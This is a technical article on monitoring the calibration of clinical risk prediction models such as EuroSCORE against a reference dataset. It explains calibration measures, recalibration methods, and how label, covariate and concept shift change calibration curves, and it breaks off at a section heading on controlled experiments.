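# Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts against a reference dataset

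## Calibration, its measures and the reference dataset

EuroSCORE is a statistical model that estimates the chance that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model's average estimate was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average estimate had risen to 7.6%, while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The model still separated riskier patients from safer ones about as well as before. Its estimates rose because patients had become older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. Outcomes had meanwhile improved, but the formula dated from 1999 and could not reflect that. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2012) attributes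 the introduction of a successor, EuroSCORE II, to this progressive loss of calibration.

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a model gives for an event, here a death. Forecasts are calibrated if, for every p, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases that receive the forecast p, that is, P(event | forecast = p) = p. A calibration curve plots the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis against the forecast on the horizontal axis. A common method, described in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, is to sort the cases into ten equal groups by forecast and plot each group's event frequency against its average forecast. The curve follows the diagonal if calibration is perfect and runs below it where forecasts are too high.

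Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank events above non-events. It is usually measured by the c-statistic, which for yes-or-no events equals the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The c-statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. EuroSCORE's c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. The c-statistic depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model can keep its discrimination and lose its calibration. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that dividing every forecast by 100 would not change the AUROC.

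The loss matters whenever a decision depends on a threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were almost equal, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham's forecasts were too high, and at the usual 20% threshold it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

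### The measures

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients from a year when its model worked well. The model gave 800 of them a forecast of 0.10, and 80 of those had the event. It gave the other 200 a forecast of 0.50, and 100 of those had the event. In a later year, the hospital sees the same mix of patients with the same forecasts, but only 40 patients in the first group and 60 in the second have the event. The model still ranks patients as well as before, but every forecast is now too high.

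The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) is the number of events divided by the sum of the forecasts. In the later year, the forecasts sum to 800 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.50 = 180 and there are 100 events, so O:E is 100/180 ≈ 0.56. A value below 1 means the forecasts are too high on average. The EuroSCORE averages above give an O:E of about 0.73 at the start and 0.37 at the end. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the ratio can be 1 even when forecasts are badly wrong at both ends of their range.

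The calibration intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the forecasts. Write logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The regression is

logit(chance of the event) = a + b × logit(forecast),

and b is the calibration slope. For the calibration intercept one fixes b at 1 and fits a alone. The targets are 0 for the intercept and 1 for the slope. A negative intercept means forecasts that are too high overall; a slope below 1 means forecasts that are too extreme, too close to 0 and 1. The invented hospital's later year has an intercept of −0.80 and a slope of 0.95. A thyroid cancer model in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* shows a much worse spread: on patients from outside its development data it kept an AUROC near 0.90 with a slope of only 0.304.

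The name "calibration slope" is misleading, because the slope alone does not measure calibration. Stevens and Poppe, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)* (2018), found that 30 of 40 papers that used the slope interpreted it as a measure of calibration. The invented hospital's slope of 0.95 is close to the ideal value of 1, although the model predicts almost twice as many events as occur.

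Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the n cases into bins by forecast and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / n) × |average forecast in bin − event frequency in bin|.

With one bin for each of the two forecasts, the ECE for the later year is 0.8 × |0.10 − 0.05| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.30| = 0.08. Because ECE uses absolute differences, it measures the size of the error but not its direction.

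The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. It is a proper score, meaning no forecast has a lower expected score than the true probabilities. Every proper score splits into a calibration error and a remainder that no recalibration can remove, a known result set out in *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026). In the later year the Brier score is 0.090. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.010, and the remainder is 0.080.

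| Measure | Reference year | Later year | Later year, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| O:E | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.122 | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The Brier score can mislead anyone who monitors a model over time. In the Brier row, the score improved from 0.122 to 0.090 in the year when calibration failed, because the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) fell from 18% to 10%, and rarer events are easier to forecast with a small squared error. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by taking 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to that of a constant forecast equal to the base rate. It fell from 0.17 to zero, so in the later year the model did no better on this score than a forecast of 10%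 for everybody.

### Why ECE misleads in small samples

ECE needs bins, and nobody knows the right ones in advance. Wide bins can hide errors, because forecasts that are too high may cancel those that are too low in the same bin. Narrow bins hold few cases, so chance alone moves the observed frequency away from the forecast, and ECE counts every such deviation as a positive error because it takes the absolute value. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) separates the total bias into a part from binning and a part from finite data.

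The second part can be large. If 20 cases each have a true chance of 0.30 and each receive a forecast of 0.30, the observed frequency will differ from the forecast by about 0.08 on average. A small window made up of such bins would therefore show an ECE of around 0.08 for a perfectly calibrated model, as much as the invented hospital's real failure. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 cases and 15 bins of equal width, and found that binned calibration error was systematically large. The bias is greatest for perfectly calibrated models, for which a monitor should not raise an alarm.

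Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of cases, and even less with estimators that subtract the expected noise or choose the number of bins from the data. Berta and colleagues use no bins. They fit a correction on some of the cases, measure how much it improves a suitable score on the others, and use that improvement as the estimate of calibration error. In expectation this estimate cannot exceed the true error, so it tends to be too low, whereas ECE tends to be too high. Van Calster and colleagues recommend the calibration curve, with confidence intervals, over any single number, because a model's forecasts can be too high in one range and too low in another.

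Even a curve on the diagonal can hide errors in subgroups, because it averages over everyone who receives the same forecast. That forecast can be too high for one subgroup and too low for another. The same authors consider calibration for every combination of inputs practically unachievable, but one can draw separate curves for the subgroups that matter most.

### Recalibration

Recalibration passes a model's forecasts through a fitted correction and leaves the model alone. The logistic map, known in machine learning as Platt scaling, reuses the regression above:

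logit(new forecast) = a + b × logit(old forecast).

Here a moves all forecasts up or down, and b stretches or squeezes them. With a = 0 and b = 0.63, for example, 0.90 becomes 0.80 and 0.10 becomes 0.20. For the invented hospital, the fitted values are a = −0.85 and b = 0.95, which turn 0.10 into 0.05 and 0.50 into 0.30. If b is positive, the map keeps the cases in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination.

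Temperature scaling keeps only the stretch, dividing the logit by one fitted number, the temperature. This suits forecasts that are too extreme, but it would not help the invented hospital much, because a forecast of 0.50 has a logit of zero and stays at 0.50 at any temperature. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the outcomes. It can make almost any shape of correction, but it can also fit noise more easily.

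Van Calster and colleagues apply the logistic map to ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 of them with a malignant tumour, recalibration moved O:E from 1.23 to 1.00, ECE from 0.091 to 0.017 and the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118. AUROC stayed at 0.911. They fitted and evaluated the map on the same women, so O:E had to be exactly 1. The 95% interval for the new ECE, from repeated resampling of the data, is 0.019 to 0.050, which is entirely above the estimate of 0.017. This looks like the upward bias again, because resampling adds noise and ECE counts noise as error.

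A hospital that monitors only accuracy might undo a sound recalibration. In the same study, the share of women whom the model classified correctly at the recommended 10% threshold fell from 0.79 to 0.69 after recalibration. That threshold weights a missed cancer nine times as heavily as an unnecessary extensive operation, whereas accuracy weights the two mistakes equally.

### The reference dataset

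A reference dataset is a sample with known outcomes from a period when people judged the model acceptable. Monitoring compares later data, called the current window, with this dataset. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) put the choice of such baselines and of the tolerable range of values at the very start of monitoring. Of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

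The training data are the wrong choice of reference dataset, although they are the obvious candidate. A model partly fits the noise in its training data, so it performs better there than on new cases. The average forecast also matches the event rate in the training data almost automatically, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, which makes O:E uninformative. On new cases, an overfitted model gives forecasts that are too extreme, so the calibration slope falls below 1. Someone who compared those cases with the training data might report a change even though nothing in the world had changed.

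A better choice is data from a period after training and before deployment. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) does this for X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital, with July to September 2019 for training, October to December 2019 as the reference, and January 2020 to June 2021 as the period to monitor. The reference data was also the model's validation set, which saves data but makes this reference slightly optimistic too if anyone used it to choose between models. The reference also covers only three months of the year, so if the mix of patients varies with the season, a comparison the following July will reflect seasonal differences as well as any real drift.

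A longer reference period smooths out seasonal variation, but its average event rate can lag behind the current rate. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, observe that a model built on five years of steadily rising event rates is calibrated to the middle of those years rather than the end. Likewise, if the event rate rises steadily from 10% to 15% over a five-year reference period, the average is 12.5%, which is already too low when monitoring begins.

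The number of events in a reference dataset usually matters more than the number of cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. For a full calibration curve, the 2019 article suggests a minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. At EuroSCORE's final death rate of 2.8%, a dataset would need more than 7,000 operations to include 200 deaths. A small reference dataset also makes every later comparison less precise. Suppose the event rate is 10% and the current window holds 1,000 cases. The standard error of the difference between the two event rates is 1.3 percentage points with a reference of 1,000 cases and 1.0 with a reference of 10,000. A still larger reference would barely reduce the error, because most of it then comes from the window's 1,000 cases.

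A reference dataset that moves forward in time, staying a year behind the current window, hides slow drift because the reference drifts too. EuroSCORE's O:E fell by less than 0.04 a year on average, which a year-on-year comparison could easily miss. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in monitoring input data quality by updating the baseline only from data that have passed its checks, so that the baseline cannot drift towards the fault it is meant to detect.

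The model's own influence on outcomes is harder to remove. If doctors act on high forecasts and prevent some of the deaths, the forecasts will look too high because they were useful, and a comparison with data from before deployment will show a change. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues for a group of patients whose doctors do not see the score, so that their outcomes reflect ordinary care. However, those patients miss any benefit from the score.

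### Miscalibrated, or changed?

A monitor can check whether the model is calibrated now by comparing the current calibration curve with the diagonal. It can also check whether calibration has changed since the reference period by comparing the current curve with the reference curve, whether or not the reference curve followed the diagonal.

EuroSCORE shows why testing for miscalibration and testing for a change in calibration are separate tasks. Its forecasts were already too high in 2001, so a test against the diagonal would have raised an alarm every day from the start without showing that calibration was getting worse. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* states that detecting a shift in calibration requires a well-calibrated model. That seems too strict, because the fall in O:E from 0.73 to 0.37 is clear when measured from the poor starting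 point. The practical response also differs, because a single correction is enough for a constant error but not for one that keeps growing.

Subtracting the reference period's summary measure from the current one can miss a change in calibration. If every forecast was 5 percentage points too high in the reference period and is 5 points too low now, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05 in both periods and the difference is zero. A change can also be an improvement, as when a model whose forecasts were too high becomes well calibrated.

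What produces a change is some difference between the data now and the data then. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the standard division into three:

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, while the chance of the event given the input stays the same.
- Label shift: the base rate changes, while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same.
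- Concept shift: the chance of the event given the input changes.

At least two of these kinds of shift probably affected EuroSCORE at once, because its patient population grew older and a patient of any given age and condition became more likely to survive. Each kind affects the calibration curve differently.

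## Theory of how label shift and covariate shift change a calibration curve

Let x stand for everything a model takes in about a case, and let y be the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if not. The joint distribution of the two has two factorisations:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y).

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the probability of the outcome given the input, p(y|x). Label shift changes the base rate of the outcome, p(y), but not the distribution of inputs for each outcome, p(x|y).

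Both products describe the same distribution, so a change to one factor usually alters both factors of the other product. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough. During an epidemic, a patient with a cough is much more likely than usual to have pneumonia, although the disease causes the same symptoms as before. This is label shift, but it also fits the previous section's definition of concept shift, because the chance of the event given the input has changed. Label shift is distinct in that it changes this chance by the same rule for all cases. From here on, "concept shift" means a change in p(y|x) that label shift cannot explain.

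### Label shift multiplies the odds

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). Bayes' rule gives the odds for a case with input x:

odds(event given x) = [p(y=1) / p(y=0)] × [p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=0)].

The first bracket is the odds at the base rate. The second compares how common x is among events and among non-events, and label shift leaves it unchanged. If the base rate moves from r to r′, the odds for every input therefore change by the same factor:

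k = [r′ / (1 − r′)] / [r / (1 − r)].

A calibration curve is about forecasts rather than inputs, but the step from one to the other is short. The model computes its forecast s from x alone. If the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, so do the forecasts typical of each outcome, as Lipton and colleagues prove for any fixed predictor. One can then put s in place of x in Bayes' rule. For a score that was calibrated on the reference data, the new event frequency among cases with forecast s is exactly

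s′ = k s / (1 − s + k s).

This relation holds even if the model is inaccurate or makes poor use of its inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, prove the same relation for bins of scores, with each bin's old event frequency in place of s. The correction therefore works even for a model that was miscalibrated on the reference data, as long as one applies it to the observed frequencies and not to the forecasts. In the paper's illustration, the base rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so k = 4. A forecast of 0.50 should become 0.80, and forecasts between 0.40 and 0.60 should move to between 0.73 and 0.86.

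The calibration curve bows above the diagonal when the base rate rises and below it when the base rate falls. Its ends, at forecasts of 0 and 1, do not move. The gap is widest at a forecast of 1 / (1 + √k). For k = 4, this is a forecast of 0.33, where the event now happens in 67% of cases. On the logit scale, the whole curve shifts by ln k. If the forecasts were calibrated before, the calibration intercept is now ln k, the slope is still 1, and the right recalibration is the logistic map with a = ln k and b = 1. The c-statistic does not change, because it compares the forecasts for events with those for non-events, and only the sizes of the two groups have changed.

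The correction can be very large when the event is rare. Lipton and colleagues imagine a model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January the same model classifies 5% of patients as having it. Suppose the true base rate has also risen to 5%. Then k is about 53, and a forecast of 2% should be corrected to 52%. A doctor who followed up only on uncorrected forecasts above 10% would send home patients with a roughly even chance of having pneumonia.

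*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives two conditions for the correction: the distribution of inputs for each outcome must be the same in both populations, and both outcomes must occur in both. The first condition can fail even when the new base rate is known. In the previous section's invented hospital, the base rate fell from 18% to 10%, so k = 0.51. The formula changes the forecasts of 0.10 and 0.50 to 0.053 and 0.336, but the observed frequencies were 0.05 and 0.30. The corrected forecasts are too high, averaging 11% instead of 10%, because the mix of patients did not change. Under label shift, fewer patients would have resembled those who had events in the past, and about 165 in 1,000 would have had the high forecast instead of 200.

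This suggests checking that the average forecast after the correction equals the new base rate. Passing this check is not enough, because many different sets of forecasts have the same average, and choosing between them requires an assumption about the shift. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) constructs a credit-rating example with 17 grades, in which the share of borrowers who default rises from 1% to 5% and the distribution of grades changes a lot. The odds correction gives an average forecast of 6%, which is too high. Seven other corrections give averages at or near 5%, but their forecasts for individual grades differ. Some imply that the ratings separate good borrowers from bad ones about as well as before, with a c-statistic of 0.80, while one implies a c-statistic of 0.95.

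### Covariate shift changes the mix behind each forecast

If a model's forecast equals the true p(y|x) for every input, the model stays calibrated under covariate shift, because each forecast is still correct when the mix of cases changes. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves this, provided the new data contain no kind of input that was absent before.

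Calibration is a weaker property than this. It requires only that a forecast of 0.30 be right on average among the cases that receive it. Suppose those cases come from two equally large groups, one with a true risk of 0.20 and one with a true risk of 0.40. The average is 0.30, so the model is calibrated at that score. If the riskier group grows to 90% of the cases with this score, the event frequency becomes

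0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.38,

although no patient's risk has changed. If the safer group grows to 90% instead, the frequency becomes 0.22. It can end up anywhere between the lowest and the highest true risk among the cases that share the score.

Van Amsterdam's summary is broader than the proof. According to the summary, a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated. The paper formally defines perfect calibration by averaging over all cases with the same forecast, but the proof assumes zero error at every input. The two-group example meets the definition and still loses its calibration.

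Covariate shift therefore has no characteristic calibration curve. The curve can rise above the diagonal at one score, fall below it at another and stay on it at a third. Models that ignore important inputs are the most affected, because cases with the same score differ more in true risk. At the extreme, a model that gives everyone the base rate is perfectly calibrated on the reference data, but almost any change in the patients' risk factors will miscalibrate it.

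Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, gives the general formula. Let w(x) be the ratio of the new to the old frequency of input x. Then

new event frequency at s = (average of w(x) × y) / (average of w(x)),

with both averages over the reference cases that have the score s. In the two-group example w is 0.2 for the safer group and 1.8 for the riskier one, and the formula gives 0.38 again. The curve survives a particular shift if w(x) and the outcome are unrelated among cases with the same score. A hospital that starts to receive more patients from one district will stay calibrated if, at each score, these patients have the same risk as everybody else. For the curve to survive every possible covariate shift, the score has to contain all the information about the outcome that the inputs contain.

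If label shift holds for the inputs, it also holds for any score computed from them, but this is generally not true of covariate shift. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls covariate shift "fragile" for this reason. A monitoring team that stores only forecasts and outcomes can apply the odds correction for label shift. It needs the inputs to correct for covariate shift, because without them its records do not distinguish between groups that share a score.

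A simulation by Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, shows how far covariate shift can move the calibration curve. They drew inputs for two populations from normal distributions with different covariances and gave both populations the same p(y|x). They deliberately trained a network that fitted p(y|x) poorly, then recalibrated it on the first population by isotonic regression. In that population, the event occurred in 70% to 80% of the cases with forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8, as it should. In the second population, it occurred in nearly all of them. Recalibrating on the first population could even leave forecasts for the second further from the truth than not recalibrating. The example depends on the poor fit, because a network that had learned the true p(y|x) would have been calibrated on both populations.

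One defence is to calibrate the model within many overlapping subgroups at once, a property called multicalibration. In the two-group example, such a model would forecast 0.20 for one group and 0.40 for the other, and would stay calibrated if the groups' sizes changed. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that the property carries over to a new population under covariate shift if the functions that define the subgroups can closely approximate w(x). Multicalibration is a weaker requirement than a correct forecast for every combination of inputs, but the developer has to anticipate how the population might shift.

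### The same inputs under two assumptions

Suppose a hospital must decide now whether its forecasts are still calibrated, but patient outcomes take months to arrive. In the reference data, 20% of patients have a certain feature and a risk of 0.5. The others have a risk of 0.1, so the base rate is 18%. The model's forecast for each patient equals that patient's risk. The feature now appears in 30% of patients.

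Under covariate shift the two risks stay at 0.5 and 0.1, so the forecasts remain calibrated. The new base rate is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

Under label shift what stays the same is how common the feature is among events and among non-events. Of 10,000 reference patients, 1,800 had the event and 1,000 of those had the feature, which is 55.6%. Of the 8,200 without the event, 1,000 had the feature, which is 12.2%. The new base rate r′ has to account for a feature frequency of 30%:

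0.556 r′ + 0.122 (1 − r′) = 0.30, so r′ = 0.41.

The factor k is then (0.41/0.59) / (0.18/0.82) = 3.17, and the forecasts of 0.50 and 0.10 should read 0.76 and 0.26.

| Per 10,000 patients | Reference | Now, if covariate shift | Now, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the feature | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Events among them | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,281 |
| Patients without the feature | 8,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
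| Events among them | 800 | 700 | 1,825 |
| Base rate | 18% | 22% | 41% |
| Correct forecasts | 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.76 and 0.26 |

The hospital can observe only the rows that count patients, and in those rows the last two columns are identical. More patients without outcomes would not help, because both assumptions imply the same data for them. But if the hospital treats everyone with a risk above 20%, it should treat 30% of its patients under covariate shift and all of them under label shift.

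*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new unlabelled data can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift uniquely determine p(y|x) there. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough, but the two generally give different answers. A method that is right under one can be wrong under the other, and no amount of unlabelled data will reveal the error. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) observes that estimates under the two assumptions "tend to differ conspicuously", as 22% and 41% do here.

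Unlabelled data can sometimes rule label shift out. Under label shift, the new inputs must be a mixture of the old events and the old non-events, so the feature must appear in between 12.2% and 55.6% of patients. If it appeared in 60%, no base rate would fit. This condition is more demanding with many inputs, and Tasche's credit example is designed to violate it. But a mixture that fits does not prove label shift, as the 30% case shows. Covariate shift is harder to rule out, because unlabelled data are always consistent with unchanged risks as long as every current input also occurs in the reference data.

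The two assumptions can also both be true. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of populations in which the inputs completely separate events from non-events. The correct forecasts are then all 0 or 1, and the odds correction does not change them, so the ambiguity does not affect the forecasts.

If these were the only two possibilities, outcomes for 100 randomly chosen current patients would be enough to tell the hospital which had occurred. The expected number of events is 22 under covariate shift and 41 under label shift, with a standard deviation of four or five in each case. Once both samples have outcomes, the hospital can also test separately for a change in each factor of the joint distribution, as in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022).

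### Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged

If p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not, the model receives the same mix of inputs and produces the same mix of forecasts as before. A monitor that compares only inputs or scores with the reference dataset therefore cannot detect the change in outcomes, however large it is. This happened in the invented hospital's later year, when only the outcomes changed.

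The calibration curve can change even when the base rate stays the same. In the ambiguity example, suppose the risk falls from 0.5 to 0.3 among patients with the feature and rises from 0.1 to 0.15 among the rest. The base rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.18, as before. The observed-to-expected ratio is still 1, but the high forecasts are now much too high and the low ones too low. Someone who receives only a monthly total of events would miss this, because detecting it requires matching outcomes with individual forecasts.

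Concept shift can give the calibration curve almost any shape, including the one that label shift produces. So if the calibration curve worsens while the c-statistic stays steady, that is only weak evidence of label shift. The invented hospital's c-statistic, for example, stayed steady even though its change was not label shift.

Simple averages can sometimes rule out an explanation. Under label shift, a falling death rate should lower the average forecast, because fewer patients resemble those who died. EuroSCORE's average forecast rose while the death rate fell, so label shift alone cannot explain both changes. Covariate shift alone could explain them only if the formula's forecasts had been badly wrong from the start for the groups of patients that became more common. A much more plausible explanation is that the risk fell for comparable patients, which is a concept shift.

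Multicalibration over subgroups of inputs does not protect against concept shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends multicalibration to this case by defining the groups through both inputs and outcomes. To ensure robustness, the groups must include every ratio by which the joint distribution might change, which amounts to knowing the possible concept shifts in advance.

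### Guarantees for reweighted calibration

If the shift has a known form, one can reweight the reference cases to represent the current ones. Under covariate shift, each case gets the weight w(x), which in the two-group example is 0.2 for the safer group and 1.8 for the riskier group. If 1,000 reference cases have a forecast of 0.30, with 100 events among 500 cases from the safer group and 200 events among 500 cases from the riskier group, the weighted frequency is (0.2 × 100 + 1.8 × 200) / (0.2 × 500 + 1.8 × 500) = 0.38. This is the correct frequency for the new population, and calculating it requires no new outcomes.

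Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove how accurate this is in finite samples. They sort n reference cases into B bins that hold about equal numbers and compute the weighted event frequency in each. Suppose w(x) is known exactly and always lies between two positive limits L and U. Then, given enough cases, with probability at least 1 − α the error in every bin is at most

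c × (U/L)² × √(B ln(6B/α) / (2n)),

where c is a constant that does not depend on the data. The result holds for any model and any distribution that meets the conditions.

The factor (U/L)² greatly increases the number of cases the guarantee requires. In the two-group example U/L is 9, so the bound is 81 times what it would be without a shift, and bringing it back down would take 6,561 times as many cases. The actual loss of precision is far smaller. By the usual formula for weighted averages, these weights make the sample about as informative as an unweighted one 61% of its size. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that a few cases with very large weights can cause problems.

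In practice w(x) is unknown, so one has to estimate it from unlabelled inputs. Gupta and colleagues prove that the reweighted frequencies become calibrated in the limit if the estimate converges to the true w(x) for all inputs. The result doesn't bound the error at any particular sample size. They call the problem "hopeless" if w is unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved.

The populations also have to overlap. A hospital that starts to admit children cannot calibrate its forecasts for them by reweighting its adult patients, because w(x) is infinite for an input that never occurred before. Pampari and Ermon's method has the same limit. They use the weights to fit an ordinary recalibration map, such as temperature scaling, by minimising a weighted loss on the reference data, and prove that the expected value of this loss equals the loss on the new population. The resulting forecasts may still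 be miscalibrated, since even the best single temperature can leave errors. The more the populations differ, the more the weighted loss can vary from sample to sample.

Gupta and colleagues give a related reason for using bins. They prove that no recalibration method that keeps distinct scores distinct, as Platt scaling and temperature scaling do, can guarantee calibration for every model and distribution, even with unlimited data. Such methods still work well on a given dataset if the true correction has roughly the shape they assume. Under label shift, for example, the true correction is exactly the logistic map.

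Label shift is easier to correct because there is much less to estimate. With two outcomes, events get the weight r′/r and non-events get (1 − r′)/(1 − r), so the new base rate r′ is the only unknown on the new data. The bound by Podkopaev and Ramdas has two parts: the error in the reference frequencies multiplied by 2κ, where κ is the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller, and a term that grows with the error in the estimated weights. When the base rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and κ is 4. With ten bins of 1,000 reference cases each, their theorem puts every reference frequency within 0.058 of its true value with 95% probability. After the shift, the guarantee loosens to 0.46, which is too loose to be of much use, even if the new base rate is known exactly.

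This bound is also pessimistic, because the slope of the odds correction never exceeds κ. With known weights, an error of 0.058 can grow to at most 0.23, and it grows that much only for forecasts near zero. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas obtained nearly perfect calibration after the shift with either true or estimated weights, while the uncorrected forecasts remained clearly miscalibrated.

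### When each assumption is plausible

We cannot choose between covariate shift and label shift using data without outcomes, so we have to rely on knowledge of how the data arise, usually the direction of cause and effect. Covariate shift is plausible if the inputs cause the outcome, because a new population may have different inputs while the process that turns them into outcomes stays the same. Label shift is plausible if the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. A new population may then have more of the disease, while the disease presents in the same way.

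Van Amsterdam applies the idea to medicine. Prognosis, such as forecasting heart attacks from age and cholesterol, tends to run from cause to effect, so calibration should transfer better to new settings than discrimination. Diagnosis, such as recognising pneumonia from a raised temperature, tends to run from effect to cause, so the reverse should hold. Some inputs are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. For example, yellow fingers are associated with lung cancer because smoking produces both, so p(y|x) and p(x|y) may both change if the share of smokers changes.

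He tested part of this theory on 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models, by comparing each model's c-statistic in a new population with the original one. The relative change varied about 8 times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). This agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and many of the others re-tested the same prognostic model, so they were not independent observations. The data contained no usable measure of calibration, so he could not test the half of the theory about calibration, which matters most for a calibration monitor.

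Real models rarely fit one category. A diagnostic model may use age, which helps cause the disease, alongside symptoms, which result from it. Disease can also look different where it is more common, for example because a specialist hospital sees more advanced cases. In that case, p(x|y) changes along with the base rate. Researchers sometimes disagree about the category too. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) discusses a recalibration method for classifiers trained on roughly balanced classes and then used where a few classes dominate. The method's inventors describe this setting as covariate shift, but Moreo argues that it is label shift because only the class proportions have changed.

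### When shifts mix

If inputs and base rate shift together without restriction, unlabelled data cannot determine the new risks. Several models of mixed shift impose a restriction that keeps the problem manageable. One of them, factorizable joint shift, assumes that the frequency of each combination of input x and outcome y changes by a factor u(x) × v(y). Covariate shift and label shift are special cases. The odds still change by the same factor at every input, but this factor no longer equals the k computed from the base rates.

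In the ambiguity example, suppose the observed new base rate is 30%, between the 22% and the 41%. The ordinary odds correction, with k = 1.95, gives forecasts of 0.66 and 0.18, which average 32%. Under factorizable joint shift, we instead choose the factor that makes the forecasts average 30%, which is 1.70 and gives forecasts of 0.63 and 0.16. But forecasts of 0.50 and 0.21 would also average 30%, and they would be right if only the patients without the feature had become riskier. We can distinguish these possibilities by the event frequency in each group, but not by the total number of events.

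*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the base rate to change by a different amount at each value of a few inputs z, such as age, while the remaining inputs keep the same distribution given the outcome and z. For example, a disease might become more common among the old but not the young, while its symptoms at each age stay the same. The odds correction then holds within each age group, with a separate k for each. A single correction for everyone would leave the forecasts too low for the old and too high for the young, even if the overall curve looked better.

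*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) studies a similar restriction, called sparse joint shift, in which the outcome and a small number of inputs shift together. It proves that unlabelled data can then identify the new distribution if the remaining inputs differ enough between the groups. If they don't, two different shifts can again produce the same distribution of inputs.

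## Controlled experiments on calibration under shifted data

The corrections for label shift and covariate shift work only if the shift has the assumed form. Researchers can also test calibration directly by deliberately changing the data and comparing calibration before and after. Most of these experiments use models that choose an answer, such as a label for a photograph. The event being forecast is that the chosen answer is right, so the model's confidence is the forecast and its accuracy is the base rate. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

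### Distorted images and scrambled inputs

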